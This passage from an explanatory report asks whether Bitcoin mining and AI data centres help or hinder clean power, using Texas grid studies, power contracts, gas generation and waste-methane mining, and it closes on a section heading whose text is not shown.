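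So it is reasonable to fund AI research on batteries and catalysts while building wind farms and power lines. The research looks like a bad bet only when it replaces that construction. This holds even if the world misses its climate goals anyway, as Schmidt says and as may well happen. Every year of emissions at the present rate adds about another 0.02°C, whether or not the world has already passed the limit it set.

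## Whether new electricity demand helps clean power: Bitcoin mining in Texas and AI data centres

Some defenders of Bitcoin mining and AI data centres say that their demand for electricity can help to get wind and solar farms built. On a windy night, wind farms in some regions produce more electricity than people can use or power lines can carry. The price falls to zero or below, and some turbines have to stop. On a hot, still evening there may be barely enough electricity to meet demand. A large customer that bought the surplus and switched off in shortages would help at both times, and its payments might lead investors to build more wind and solar farms.

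Texas is the best place to test whether new electricity demand helps clean power. It has plenty of wind and sun, and its main power grid has few links to neighbouring grids. Many Bitcoin miners moved there after China banned mining in June 2021. Gill, Stinner and Tyrell (2026), in *Local electricity price effects of Bitcoin mining in renewable-rich energy systems*, counted 30 mines operating in Texas at the end of 2024. Together they could draw 4,789 megawatts (MW), about half of the US total. AI companies are now moving onto some of the same sites.

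### Three ways a flexible customer could help

The claim combines three mechanisms, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

*Using surplus power* means running on electricity that would otherwise go to waste. This causes no emissions from power plants while the surplus lasts. But a mining machine costs the same whether it runs or not, so its owner wants it to run as much as possible. *Can Bitcoin Stop Climate Change?* (Ibañez and Freier) cites an estimate that most mines could not survive running less than 60% of the time, even with extremely cheap electricity. Few places have surplus power for 60% of the year, so a mine that buys it will usually run on ordinary power as well.

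Mining is technically well suited to *demand response*, which means switching off when power is short. *Bitcoin's Carbon Footprint Revisited*, a later version of the same review, points out that the machines can stop in less than a second without losing work, because each guess is independent of the last. By contrast, if an aluminium smelter stops for too long, the metal can solidify in its pots.

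*Financing new plants* means that the customer's payments lead investors to build wind or solar farms they otherwise would not have. This could matter most, since a wind farm runs for about 25 years. It is also the hardest to show, because extra demand raises the income of gas and coal plants too.

### How Texas pays miners to stop

Riot Platforms owns one of the largest Bitcoin mines in the world, at Rockdale in Texas. In a monthly update, Riot (2023) reports that it buys electricity in advance under long-term contracts, and that it can stop mining and sell the power back when the market price rises. The company also takes part in demand response programmes, through which ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, pays large users to be ready to cut their consumption.

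In a hypothetical example, a miner buys electricity under contract at $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and can use each MWh to mine $100 worth of bitcoin. Mining earns $70 per MWh, but if the market price jumps to $2,000 on a hot afternoon, selling the power back earns $1,970.

During a heatwave in August 2023, Riot cut its power use by more than 95% at times of peak demand, according to The Block's *Riot compensated $30 million to shut off Texas bitcoin miners in August* (2023). It received $31.7 million in credits that month, more than in all of 2022. The Texas Tribune's *Texan Bitcoin miners profit by using less electricity* (2024) reports that $24.2 million of this came from selling power back, and that Riot sold 300 bitcoins for $8.6 million. At that price, the 333 bitcoins it mined in August were worth about $9.5 million, less than a third of the credits.

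Miners can cut their electricity use sharply in an emergency. Stoll and colleagues calculated that miners switched off as much as 38% of the Bitcoin network's computing power when a winter storm hit North America in December 2022. The network drew about 15.4 gigawatts (GW) three months later, so the cut was probably around 6 GW, the output of six large nuclear reactors. Some of it may have been involuntary, because the storm damaged one of Riot's buildings, and 17,040 of the company's machines were still out of action the following August.

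Counting all 6 GW as a gain for the grid would be a mistake, because a mine that shuts down in a shortage only frees power it was using itself. Other customers are left about where they would have been without the mine. They are better off only if the mine's demand at other times had already led someone to build more power plants.

### How often miners stop

A miner with no contract to honour should stop when the electricity for an hour of mining costs more than the bitcoins it earns. Dividing those earnings by the electricity used gives a break-even price. In early 2025 the network's machines made about 795 million trillion guesses a second. A typical new machine made 234 trillion and used 3.51 kilowatts. The network pays out 18.75 new bitcoins an hour, so at the end-of-2024 price of $93,390 the break-even was

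18.75 × $93,390 × (234 ÷ 795,000,000) ÷ 0.00351 MWh ≈ $147 per MWh

This figure excludes transaction fees, which would raise it slightly. It is more than three times the average night-time price of $40.50 that Gill and colleagues found in Texan mining counties before the mines opened.

Bruno, Weber and Yates (2022), in *Can Bitcoin Mining Increase Renewable Electricity Capacity?*, made a similar calculation for the best mining machine of 2022. It broke even at an electricity price of $155 per MWh when bitcoin was at its lowest price of the previous year, and $607 when bitcoin was at its highest. In their Texas price data, electricity cost less than $155 in 98.4% of hours and less than $607 in 99.4%. A miner who shut down above these prices would stop for about 140 hours a year at the lowest bitcoin price and about 50 at the highest.

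Older mining machines break even at a lower electricity price, so they stop more often. Ibañez and Freier cite a study of Texas in which miners on demand response contracts ran 99.7% of the time, compared with 85% for miners who followed the market price.

Actual consumption follows the same pattern, with users stopping mainly at extremes. In *High Resolution Modeling and Analysis of Cryptocurrency Mining's Impact on Power Grids*, Menati, Zheng and colleagues (2022) obtained five-minute readings from large flexible users in Texas. During a hot fortnight in July 2022, these users' consumption fell clearly as prices rose, with a correlation of −0.52. From January 2021 to October 2022 as a whole, there was almost no correlation (−0.04).

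Bitcoin miners can help prevent blackouts by stopping for a few hours a year, but this does little for the climate. In a simulation by Menati and colleagues, a Texas grid with 10 GW of added mines ran short of power for nearly 25 hours a year, or 0.3% of the time, and the miners could prevent the added shortages by stopping in those hours. The researchers found that this flexibility made no significant difference to emissions per MWh. Even a mine that stops for 140 hours a year uses only 1.6% less electricity than one that never stops. If the power plants running in those hours emit twice as much per MWh as usual, the mine's emissions fall by about 3%.

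For a larger climate benefit, miners would have to adjust their electricity use to the ordinary daily and weekly swings in wind and sun. Gill and colleagues tested whether miners do this, using prices at 649 points on the Texas grid from 2021 to 2024. They compared the change in prices after a mine opened with the change over the same period in counties without one. This method, difference-in-differences, controls for anything that affects the whole state equally, such as the price of gas.

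After mines opened, night-time prices rose by $8.10 per MWh, or 19.9%, with no reliable effect during the day. Buying up surplus wind power would also push up the price, but two other results suggest that this doesn't explain the rise. It should have reduced the number of hours with negative prices, but there were about as many as before. It also should not have raised prices when power was already expensive, but the share of night-time hours that counted as high-priced rose by 8.1 percentage points from a baseline of 32.8%.

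On most nights, the Bitcoin mines operated like any other large customer and kept running after the surplus had gone. Miners had chosen counties where renewables made up more than 66% of generating capacity, compared with 38% elsewhere, but most of that capacity was there before they arrived.

The study leaves out five of the 21 Texan counties with large mines, including the one with Riot's mine at Rockdale, because that mine opened before the price data begin. New solar farms and AI data centres could also have affected Texan prices during these years, though the night-time result hardly changes when data after 2023 are excluded. Prices are also only an indirect guide to emissions. The higher night-time prices could even support the case for mining, because Texan wind farms produce a lot of their power at night and now earn more for it. Gill and colleagues leave open whether this has led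 anyone to build more wind farms.

### More wind farms and more emissions

Bruno and colleagues modelled how Texas would generate its electricity in the long run. In the model, investors build wind, solar and gas plants until the last plant of each type only just covers its costs. The researchers ran it without Bitcoin mining, with all of the world's Bitcoin mining in Texas, and with miners that the grid operator could switch off whenever wind and solar output was lower than expected.

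| | No Bitcoin | Bitcoin | Bitcoin with flexible miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind capacity (GW) | 34 | 75 | 83 |
| Solar capacity (GW) | 49 | 58 | 58 |
| Efficient gas plants (GW) | 27 | 43 | 29 |
| Gas plants for peak hours (GW) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Renewable share of generation | 61% | 63% | 74% |
| CO2 (million tonnes a year) | 46 | 75 | 49 |

In the model, mining leads to more wind farms, as advocates claim, and wind capacity more than doubles. But emissions rise by 62%, because the mines also need power when the wind drops and investors build gas plants to supply it. The model's emission factor for gas implies that about a third of the extra electricity comes from gas plants and most of the rest from wind. This electricity emits roughly 0.12 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, much less than the present US grid, but those emissions are additional because Texas would not have needed the electricity without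 the mines.

With flexible miners, the increase shrinks to 2 million tonnes, the result supporters of mining have most reason to quote. It depends on miners shutting off far more often than real ones do. In the model, wind output has three equally likely levels each hour, so it falls short in about a third of all hours. A Texan miner with new machines stops in perhaps 1–2% of hours. Bruno and colleagues also warn that a high bitcoin price could make miners unwilling to shut off.

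Other assumptions also favour clean power. The researchers set the cost of building wind and solar farms a quarter below their baseline to reflect American subsidies, which Congress has since voted to phase out. On the other hand, they left out batteries and the possibility that building more wind farms makes later ones cheaper. Their results are for Texas, where wind and sun are unusually good. Even in their most favourable scenario, Bitcoin mining slightly increases total emissions.

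### A coal plant with its own Bitcoin mine

Scrubgrass is a small power plant in Pennsylvania that burns waste from old coal mines. Its owner, Stronghold Digital Mining, installed Bitcoin mining machines there and can use the plant's electricity to run them or sell it to the grid. *Bitcoin and Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (Papp, Almond and Zhang, 2023) compared the plant's daily emissions with the bitcoin price over nearly five years.

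Bitcoin's price makes a good natural experiment because it changes daily for reasons unrelated to Scrubgrass, which mined less than 0.2% of the world's bitcoins. The researchers adjusted for the season and the price of coal, and also tried adjusting for either the local electricity price or the power needed to mine a bitcoin. When bitcoin's price rose by 10%, the plant's CO2 emissions rose by about 7% within the same two-week period of constant mining difficulty. Across the whole study, the rise was 3–4%, an estimate that also reflects investment in better machines.

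The same pattern was absent at Scrubgrass before the mining began, and at five similar waste-coal plants with no known mines. This makes it hard to attribute the result to some other trend in the power market.

The plant emitted about 1,060 tonnes of CO2 a day in the mining years, down from about 1,700 between 2013 and 2017. But Papp and colleagues argue that the plant would have closed without mining, in which case Bitcoin increased its emissions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, listed it in 2012 among coal plants that were "ripe for retirement". Of the 137 other plants on that list with available data, 87 have since shut, so closure was likely but not certain.

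If Scrubgrass would have closed without mining, mining there causes 1.37 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. If it would have kept selling power to the grid, mining causes the emissions of the other plants that replaced that power, which the researchers put at about 0.52 kg per kilowatt-hour. Mining adds emissions in both cases, but the amount differs by a factor of 2.6 depending on what the plant would have done without it. One plant this dirty cannot represent the whole industry, but it shows that mining revenue can finance coal power as well as wind power.

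### What a clean-power share leaves out

Mining companies often answer their critics with the share of clean power in their electricity supply. Stoll and colleagues quote an industry figure of 58.9% for Bitcoin mining as a whole. Their own study covered 13 listed companies with a quarter of the network's computing power, and found that these companies' American mines emitted 7.2 million tonnes of CO2 a year, more than the state of Vermont. Almost half of the companies' US computing power was in Texas, as Stoll, Klaaßen and colleagues (2023) add in *Climate Impacts of Bitcoin Mining in the U.S.*

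Those emissions figures are based on grid averages. Guidi and colleagues instead traced the supply of the 34 largest American mines to particular power plants, and found a fossil fuel share of 85%. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Bitcoin mining increases levels of air pollution harmful to human health*, they located the mines from land records, company filings, satellite images and interviews, and identified 635 power plants that supplied them. Some plants were in other states: a mine in North Carolina, for example, drew on a plant in Kentucky whose smoke drifted into Illinois.

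Neither kind of average share can show whether mining helps. In the model by Bruno and colleagues, adding the mines raises the renewable share of the grid from 61% to 63% but also raises emissions by 29 million tonnes. The share and emissions can both rise because the total amount of electricity grows, so a company could accurately report the higher share even though emissions had increased.

Ibañez and Freier defend using a grid's average emissions. They describe the view that there is no reason to favour older customers over newer ones, so if a gas plant starts up because a Bitcoin mine, a school and a bakery are all using power, the mine alone shouldn't be blamed. This is a fair point about who is responsible for emissions, but it doesn't help decide whether to add the mine, because the school and the bakery are there in both cases. Their stronger argument is that critics should be consistent,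 and not use the grid average where it is dirty and marginal emissions where the average is clean.

Marginal emissions also depend on where a mine connects to the grid. Menati and colleagues found that adding mines near wind and solar farms could cause about as much CO2 per MWh as the grid's average. A wind farm that already sells everything it produces has no extra power to offer, so another plant has to supply the mine. Adding the mines where electricity prices were unusually low cut the figure to less than half the average. Low prices often mean that transmission lines are too full to carry cheap power elsewhere, so a new customer nearby can use it. If too many mines connect there, however, they use up the spare power and the advantage disappears.

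### The studies that favour mining

Ibañez and Freier make the most thorough case for mining as a climate tool in their review, but they conclude only that a net reduction in emissions is "plausible". Freier works for Energiequelle, a German company that develops wind and solar farms.

One of the strongest results cited for flexible data centres is a simulation of the Texas grid by the consultancy IdeaSmiths and Lancium, a company that designs data centres to switch off easily. When the grid had more wind power than it could use, adding highly flexible data centres reduced total CO2. In a shortage, the operator could switch them off instead of starting a gas plant. The data centres also brought in more extra clean power than they used, by making wind farms more profitable. The mechanism is sound, but it depends on data centres stopping whenever the wind drops, and price evidence from Texas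 suggests that most mines don't.

A more practical idea is for miners to buy power from new wind farms that are waiting for a grid connection. A farm may wait years for permission to connect, earning nothing. If a miner puts machines beside it and buys all its output in the meantime, the farm may get built sooner, and no gas plant has to generate more to supply the miner because the site isn't on the grid. Once the farm is connected, the miner can move its machines elsewhere. This would pass the test of additionality if the farm's investors would otherwise have waited, but not if the miner stayed and kept the power from other customers.

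Advocates also argue that clean miners drive out dirty ones. Because the reward is fixed, every new wind-powered machine takes some income from a coal-powered one, and the least profitable miners have to stop. Like Ethereum's move away from proof of work, this can shrink only the currency's own footprint.

Ibañez and Freier also say that mining could make things worse by keeping fossil plants open or using up renewable power that other customers would have bought. They compare mining with other ways to use surplus power. Batteries are the most important of these because they return most of the power in the evening, while a mine returns none. They reply that batteries are expensive and fill up after a few hours, while a mine can absorb surplus wind power for days. That is an advantage, but a mine that bought power only during such spells would stand idle for most of the year.

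### What clean-power contracts do for AI

The owners of AI data centres have much more money than Bitcoin miners to spend on clean power. They usually spend it through a power purchase agreement, a promise to buy a plant's output at an agreed price for 10 to 20 years. A developer with such a contract can borrow more cheaply, which may determine whether a wind farm gets built. In 2024, for example, Microsoft signed an agreement with the investment company Brookfield for more than 10.5 GW of new renewable capacity between 2026 and 2030. At a load factor of 30%, that would generate about 28 terawatt-hours a year, roughly what 3 GW of data centres use when running around the clock.

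Even a contract for a new solar farm doesn't always cancel a data centre's emissions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre uses 100 MW day and night, or 876,000 MWh a year, and its owner pays for a solar farm that generates the same amount. The plants that respond to changes in demand emit 0.30 tonnes of CO2 per MWh when the sun is up and 0.45 when it is down. The solar farm therefore avoids 0.30 tonnes per MWh, or 263,000 tonnes a year. The data centre uses 60% of its power when the sun is down, so it causes an average of 0.39 tonnes per MWh, or 342,000 tonnes a year. The company can report that it runs on 100% renewable power while its net effect is an extra 79,000 tonnes a year. If somebody would have built the solar farm anyway, the net effect is the full 342,000.

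Nuclear and geothermal plants avoid the timing problem because they run day and night. Their benefit depends on whether the contract adds a plant. Four well-known deals show the range of outcomes.

| Buyer and plant | Capacity | What the contract adds |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois | 1,100 MW | Keeps an existing plant open after a state subsidy ends |
| Microsoft, Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Restarts a reactor that closed in 2019 |
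| Google, reactors designed by Kairos Power | 500 MW by 2035 | New plants of a new type |
| Google, Fervo geothermal plant in Nevada | 115 MW | A new plant |

Meta's contract avoids emissions only if the Clinton plant would otherwise have closed. Its owner had threatened to close it some years earlier, and Illinois kept it open with the subsidy. If the plant would have stayed open without Meta, the data centres take clean power that other customers were already using, and gas plants make up the difference. The Three Mile Island deal more clearly adds clean power, because the reactor was producing none.

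Google's two contracts are small, but they could help make later plants of the same types cheap enough for everybody else, as happened with solar panels. Early plants of any type are expensive, and few utilities want to pay for them. The IEA reports that a data-centre operator has also agreed to buy from a battery project that will store four times as much energy as the previous record-holder. Nobody can yet say how much such deals have reduced the cost of long-lasting batteries or new reactors, or whether they will.

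### Gas turbines and old coal plants

The same companies want power quickly, and gas is often what they can get. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, partly because of data centres. The IEA expects data centres to have 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation by 2030, mostly in the United States, where developers do not want to wait for grid connections. Satellite images suggest that construction had begun at about a fifth of the planned projects, so many may never be built.

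If those plants run at an average of 60% of capacity and emit 0.45 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, they will emit roughly 35 to 64 million tonnes a year. That is about 20–35% of the emissions from powering all the world's data centres in 2024. Leaks from gas wells and pipelines would add to the total.

Making a data centre independent of the grid also wastes generating capacity. The IEA finds that the owner has to build 30–70% more gas capacity than the data centre needs, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. If the same turbines were connected to the grid, they could provide backup for thousands of customers. Turbines are scarce at the moment, so one that stands idle at a data centre may be one that a utility wanted to use in place of a coal plant.

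Some utilities are keeping coal plants open for longer than planned. In 2025 Georgia Power won approval to run coal units into the 2030s that it had planned to close by the end of 2028, and data centres account for most of the growth in demand it expects. In Nebraska, the Omaha Public Power District postponed the end of coal burning at its North Omaha plant from 2023 to 2026. Critics blamed the large data centres that Google and Meta have nearby, while the utility pointed to delays in connecting the new gas plants that were to replace the coal. Both explanations are probably right, because with less demand the utility could have managed without the new plants for longer.

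An assessment that counts the contracts should also count these delays. A 500 MW coal unit that runs half the time for seven extra years emits around 15 million tonnes of CO2 in total. The net increase is smaller, because gas plants would otherwise have supplied some of that power, but offsetting it would still take many new solar farms.

### AI data centres that cut their load

A data centre that could reduce its consumption when power is short would require fewer new power plants. Operators used to assume they could not do this, because customers expect their websites to work at all times. AI has made it somewhat easier. Model training does not have to finish at a particular minute, and companies can postpone some other tasks or move them to another region.

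In May 2025 the software company Emerald AI tested this in Phoenix with Oracle, Nvidia and a local utility. They used a cluster of 256 AI chips running a mix of jobs, only some of which customers were willing to have slowed down. On a day of high demand, the software cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours while staying within the limits set for each job. Google had already cut the power used for machine learning during three grid events in 2024, with the Omaha utility, and in 2025 it signed similar agreements with utilities in Indiana and Tennessee.

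These tests show that cuts of this size are technically possible. They are weaker evidence of how a whole data centre would behave, because a cluster of 256 chips uses only a fraction of a megawatt, the partners chose the mixture of jobs, and three hours is short compared with a winter storm that lasts for days.

Even so, the potential is large. In 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the existing US grid could supply another 76 GW of steady demand if the new customers cut back when power was short, by a total of just 0.25% of their yearly consumption. As the simulation of Texan mines also showed, grids have spare capacity in all but a few hours of the year.

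Much of the spare capacity consists of gas and coal plants that stand idle for part of the day. Flexible data centres would let the country add 76 GW of demand without building new plants, by running existing ones more. That would avoid some new gas turbines, which might otherwise run for 30 years, but it would raise emissions immediately unless new clean plants opened at the same time.

How a data centre reduces its demand on the grid also affects emissions. If it slows down its computers, it uses less power. If it starts its diesel generators, the grid gets the same relief, but the emissions now come from the data centre, and diesel generators are usually dirtier than the gas plants they replace. Batteries are a better option. AI servers can change their power use by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, so data centres increasingly need batteries just to smooth their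 own load. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. With the right payments, operators could charge them at midday and run on them in the evening.

### From Bitcoin mines to AI hosting

In Texas, AI data centres are replacing some of the bitcoin mining that companies promoted as flexible electricity demand. Mining companies own land with large grid connections, which is what AI developers most want. Riot sold 20,264 bitcoins in the first nine months of 2026 and raised about $1.5 billion, mostly to build data centres, according to NewsBTC's *Riot Sells More Than 20,000 Bitcoin as AI Data-Centre Contracts Reach $38B* (2026). Core Scientific, the largest listed miner in 2022, earned $215.4 million from hosting other companies' computers in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than in the previous quarter, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation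 Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026).

Riot's latest contract suggests what this will do to flexibility. A Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026), gives the terms. An unnamed AI developer will rent 910 MW of capacity at Riot's site in Corsicana for 15 years, in stages from September 2027. The rent averages about $1.8 billion a year, and the tenant owes it on the full 910 MW whether or not it uses the power. Spread over every hour of the year, that is

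$1.8 billion ÷ (910 MW × 8,760 hours) ≈ $226 per MWh

The tenant also has to buy electricity and chips. If the chips and servers cost $30 million per megawatt, an illustrative but reasonable figure, and last five years, they add about $685 per MWh. A tenant would sign such a contract only if it expected the computing to be worth more than $900 per MWh, about six times the break-even price of a Bitcoin machine in early 2025. Electricity prices high enough to stop a mine would hardly matter to such a tenant.

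Riot still earned $24.7 million in credits for cutting its power use in the third quarter of 2026, alongside $116 million from mining. If AI servers take over most of its capacity, these credits will probably shrink, unless the tenants' contracts allow interruptions or Texas requires them. The state has begun to do so with a 2025 law that requires most new customers of 75 MW or more to be able to cut their demand or switch to their own backup generators in a grid emergency. This should help prevent blackouts, but it applies to only a few hours a year, so it leaves emissions in the other hours almost unchanged.

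## Mining Bitcoin with waste methane

Unlike Bitcoin mines that draw power from the Texas grid, a small part of the industry makes electricity by burning gas that oil companies and landfills throw away. This is probably the best climate argument for Bitcoin. Burning methane turns it into CO2, which warms the planet far less, so a miner who burns gas that would otherwise escape can prevent more warming than the mine causes. The benefit depends on what was happening to the gas before the miner arrived and on how completely the miner's engine burns it.

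### From waste gas to bitcoins

Oil wells usually bring up natural gas along with the oil. If there is no pipeline nearby, moving the gas can cost more than it is worth, so the operator may *vent* it (release it unburned) or *flare* it (burn it at the top of a stack). According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, companies flared about 139 billion cubic metres of gas in 2022, emitting around 357 million tonnes of CO2e. Landfills also produce unwanted gas, about half of it methane, when bacteria break down buried food and paper without oxygen. Some landfills collect the gas through pipes and burn or sell it, while others let it seep out.

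A miner can put a generator and a container of mining machines beside the well. Crusoe (2021), an American company built on this idea, described the procedure to North Dakota's legislature. The generator draws gas from the well operator's supply line. A truck delivers the container, workers align a satellite antenna for the internet connection, and the machines start within days. The flare stays as a backup. Each unit uses up to 300,000 cubic feet of gas a day and needs a plot of 50 by 75 feet. At the power output Crusoe later reported, a unit would run about 400 modern machines.

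Few other customers could use electricity in such places, because a power line or pipeline costs millions of dollars a mile. Mining machines are easy to move, need little internet capacity, and can stop when the gas runs low.

### What better combustion saves

Burning a tonne of methane completely produces 2.75 tonnes of CO2, because a CO2 molecule weighs 44/16 times as much as a methane molecule. Real flares and engines let some methane escape. If a share e of the tonne burns, the emissions in tonnes of CO2e are

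2.75e + G(1 − e)

where G is the warming from a tonne of methane compared with a tonne of CO2. For methane from fossil fuels, G is 29.8 over 100 years, slightly above the rounded 28 used earlier for the Algerian well, and 82.5 over 20 years.

| What happens to one tonne of methane | CO2e over 100 years (tonnes) | CO2e over 20 years (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Vented | 29.8 | 82.5 |
| Flare that burns 92% | 4.9 | 9.1 |
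| Flare that burns 98% | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Engine that burns 97% | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Engine that burns 99% | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Moving the gas from a 92% flare to a 99% engine saves 1.9 tonnes over 100 years, or nearly 40%. If the flare already burned 98%, the same engine saves only 0.3 tonnes, and an engine that burned 97% would increase emissions by about as much. Subtracting one case from the other gives a simple rule:

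saving = (G − 2.75) × (share the engine burns − share the flare burns)

Each percentage point corresponds to 0.27 tonnes over 100 years and 0.80 tonnes over 20. Using the 20-year period therefore almost triples the result, but it can't turn a loss into a saving.

The case for mining Bitcoin with waste methane is much stronger when the gas would otherwise be vented. Burning it in an engine that destroys 99% of the methane saves about 27 tonnes of CO2e per tonne of methane, 14 times as much as replacing a flare that destroys 92%. An ordinary flare would achieve more than nine tenths of that saving, but it costs money and earns none. A Bitcoin mine might pay for itself, so it could cut emissions where the owner has no plan or legal duty to burn the gas.

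### How completely flares and engines burn methane

Industry and governments have generally assumed that flares destroy 98% of the methane. F3UEL's *Fugitive Emissions from Flaring* summarises measurements that University of Michigan researchers and their colleagues made from aircraft over American oil fields. They found that flares destroyed only 91.1% overall. About half of the methane that escaped came from unlit flares and the rest from poor combustion, which implies that lit flares burned about 95%.

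The average is therefore a poor guide to any one site. Replacing an unlit flare with an engine has as much climate benefit as installing one at a vented well, but replacing a well-run flare has hardly any.

The amount of methane that escapes also depends on the engine. *Lean-burn* engines mix the gas with more air than it needs to burn. They use less fuel than *rich-burn* engines, which use little or no excess air, but they let more methane through unburned. Federal reporting rules, reproduced by J. J. Keller (2025), use estimates of 0.522 kg of methane released per million British thermal units of fuel for a four-stroke lean-burn engine and 0.045 kg for a rich-burn engine. That much fuel contains roughly 19 kg of methane, so the lean-burn engine releases about 2.7% of it and the rich-burn engine about 0.2%. A typical lean-burn engine therefore burns around 97.3% of its methane, which is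 more than the average flare but slightly less than a flare that works as regulators assume.

Results from field tests are more mixed. *Methane Emissions from Natural Gas Compression Operations* reports measurements of gas compressors at 24 sites in two American oil regions. The lean-burn engines released 6% less methane than the emission factor regulators were then proposing. The six rich-burn engines released about ten times their proposed factor, although they came close to it once the researchers excluded outliers. Six is a very small sample, and these engines drove compressors instead of mining generators. Still, a badly running rich-burn engine can evidently lose most of its advantage, and detecting this requires testing the exhaust.

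### Batten's 5% of global emissions

The best-known forecast comes from Batten's *Quantifying the Potential Impact of Bitcoin Mining on Global Methane Emissions*, published online in 2022. Batten claims that mining with waste methane can eliminate 5.32% of global emissions by 2045 and avoid nearly 0.15°C of warming. The paper's own figures, 0.90% from oil and gas and 4.38% from landfills, add up to 5.28%.

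Batten's estimate for oil and gas in effect corrects twice for methane that flares fail to burn. Batten starts with an IEA estimate that flares release 8 million tonnes of methane a year, and multiplies it by 3.5 because a survey in Texas and New Mexico found that official American estimates were too low by that factor. But the official estimates assumed that flares burn 98% of their methane, while the IEA had already assumed 92%. Multiplying the official 2% loss by 3.5 gives 7%, which is close to the 8% loss already in the IEA's estimate.

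The resulting estimate of 28 million tonnes would equal more than a quarter of all the gas companies flare. Batten defends the estimate as cautious because venting is more common in countries with weaker rules. That may be true, but the estimate should be based on venting data.

The landfill estimate matters more. Batten takes landfills' 15% share of American methane emissions, applies it to the world, and multiplies it by 2.27 because an aerial survey found that large Californian landfills emitted more than expected. This implies that landfills emit a third of the world's human-caused methane, whereas the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance puts their share at about 10%. With a 10% share and everything else unchanged, the landfill saving falls from 4.38% to 1.3%. Even the lower figure assumes that miners can collect nearly all the gas at the sites they reach. Aircraft detect methane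 that has already leaked through the soil or out of faulty pipes, and a generator can't burn that gas without a better collection system.

It is also unclear whether Bitcoin could use so much power. To burn the methane that a flare misses, an engine has to take the flare's whole gas supply. On Batten's assumptions about which sites are accessible, miners would have to burn roughly 110 million tonnes of methane a year. At about 4.8 MWh per tonne, the conversion Batten uses elsewhere, this would generate more than 500 TWh, over two and a half times the whole network's consumption in late 2025. The block reward will also halve five more times by 2045, so Bitcoin's price would have to rise 32-fold to keep the reward's value constant, unless fees made up the difference.

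Batten acknowledges that the paper doesn't calculate growth rates or constraints. The paper therefore estimates how much methane miners could burn if almost nothing limited them, and it gives no reason to expect that they will burn that much by 2045.

### What Crusoe achieved

Crusoe ran the largest flare-gas mining business. In 2023 its generators used 5.4 billion cubic feet of gas at 33 sites and produced 635,000 MWh of electricity for Bitcoin mining and AI computing, according to Crusoe's *Impact Report 2023* (2024). The company calculated that this kept 8,500 tonnes of methane out of the air and avoided 680,000 tonnes of CO2e.

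The assumptions, given in a footnote, are that flares burn 91.1% of the methane, that the gas is 93% methane, and that the 20-year warming factor applies. Crusoe says its engines burn 99.9% of the methane, which is plausible because they are rich-burn engines. The formula above gives almost exactly the same total as Crusoe's. The table shows how the result for the same year changes with other assumptions.

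| Flare replaced | Engine | Saving over 20 years (tonnes of CO2e) | Saving over 100 years (tonnes of CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns 91.1% | Burns 99.9% | 680,000 | 230,000 |
| Burns 95% | Burns 99.9% | 380,000 | 130,000 |
| Burns 98% | Burns 99.9% | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Burns 98% | Burns 97.3% | −54,000 | −18,000 |

The first row is reasonable if Crusoe's customers had average flares. Their flares may have been better or worse, but Crusoe's published calculation uses the average instead of measurements at each site. Chan (2022), in *Crusoe’s GHG footprint and the case for Scope 4 avoided emissions*, writes that the company regularly measures its engines' efficiency. Measuring each flare's efficiency for a few weeks before installing the generator would have allowed a direct comparison.

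Chan's accounts for 2021 also subtract Crusoe's own emissions, which many companies leave out of such claims. The avoided methane was equivalent to 220,000 tonnes of CO2 in its warming effect over 20 years, and the net saving was 81,000 tonnes. This calculation subtracts too much, because most of Crusoe's emissions were CO2 from gas that the flares would have burned anyway. Over 100 years, however, the avoided methane was equivalent to only about 80,000 tonnes of CO2, so emissions from manufacturing and transporting the equipment would offset a larger share of the benefit.

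In March 2025 Crusoe agreed to sell its flare business to NYDIG, a Bitcoin company. The business then had more than 425 mobile data centres with over 250 MW of capacity, Data Center Dynamics reported. *Crusoe's 2025 Impact Report* (Chan, 2026) says the business captured 27 billion cubic feet of gas over its lifetime. The world flares about that much every two days. Crusoe completed the sale in 2025 and now builds large AI data centres, including a 1,200 MW campus in Texas.

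The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated from its survey that stranded gas supplied 507 MW, or 3.3%, of Bitcoin's power in June 2024. If those generators ran all year and replaced average flares, they would save roughly 2 million tonnes of CO2e on the 100-year scale. Cambridge calculates that crediting miners for flared gas and similar factors could lower the network's emissions from 39.8 million tonnes to between 32.9 and 37.6 million, a reduction of at most about 17%.

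### Landfills and abandoned wells

Mining at landfills that vent their gas cuts emissions the most per machine, but few miners have used these sites. Cambridge received no data on landfill gas, though it knew of some projects. In July 2023, a Batcoinz tally by Batten, *Quantifying the EMISSION NEGATIVE COMPONENT OF the Bitcoin Network*, listed one operating landfill miner, Nodal Power, with 4.8 MW. Nodal used gas that the landfill had previously flared, so it cut emissions much less per tonne than it would have at a landfill that vents.

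Another company, Vespene, planned a 1.5 MW pilot on vented landfill gas. By the formula above, it could cut emissions by as much as about 21 MW of mining at flares that are 92% efficient. Batcoinz lists the plan but no results. It also lists four mines, totaling less than 1 MW, that run on biogas from sources such as farm waste.

Advocates also suggest using mining income to plug abandoned oil and gas wells. Stoll and colleagues cite an official estimate that the United States has 3.7 million such wells, 59% of them unplugged, and that they emit 6.9 million tonnes of CO2e a year. Stoll and colleagues consider mining a possible way to pay for the plugging, but report no project that has done it.

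The average unplugged well appears to leak far too little methane to power a mining machine. If all the methane comes from the unplugged wells, each leaks roughly 110 kg a year on average, enough to generate about 60 watts. A modern mining machine needs 3,500 watts, which would take the gas from nearly 60 such wells, while plugging a single well typically costs tens of thousands of dollars. Some wells leak far more than the average, and mining might help pay to plug them. But a miner who earns money from a leaking well has a reason to put off sealing it, so any such scheme would need a fixed date for plugging the well and money set aside in advance.

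### What would otherwise have happened to the gas

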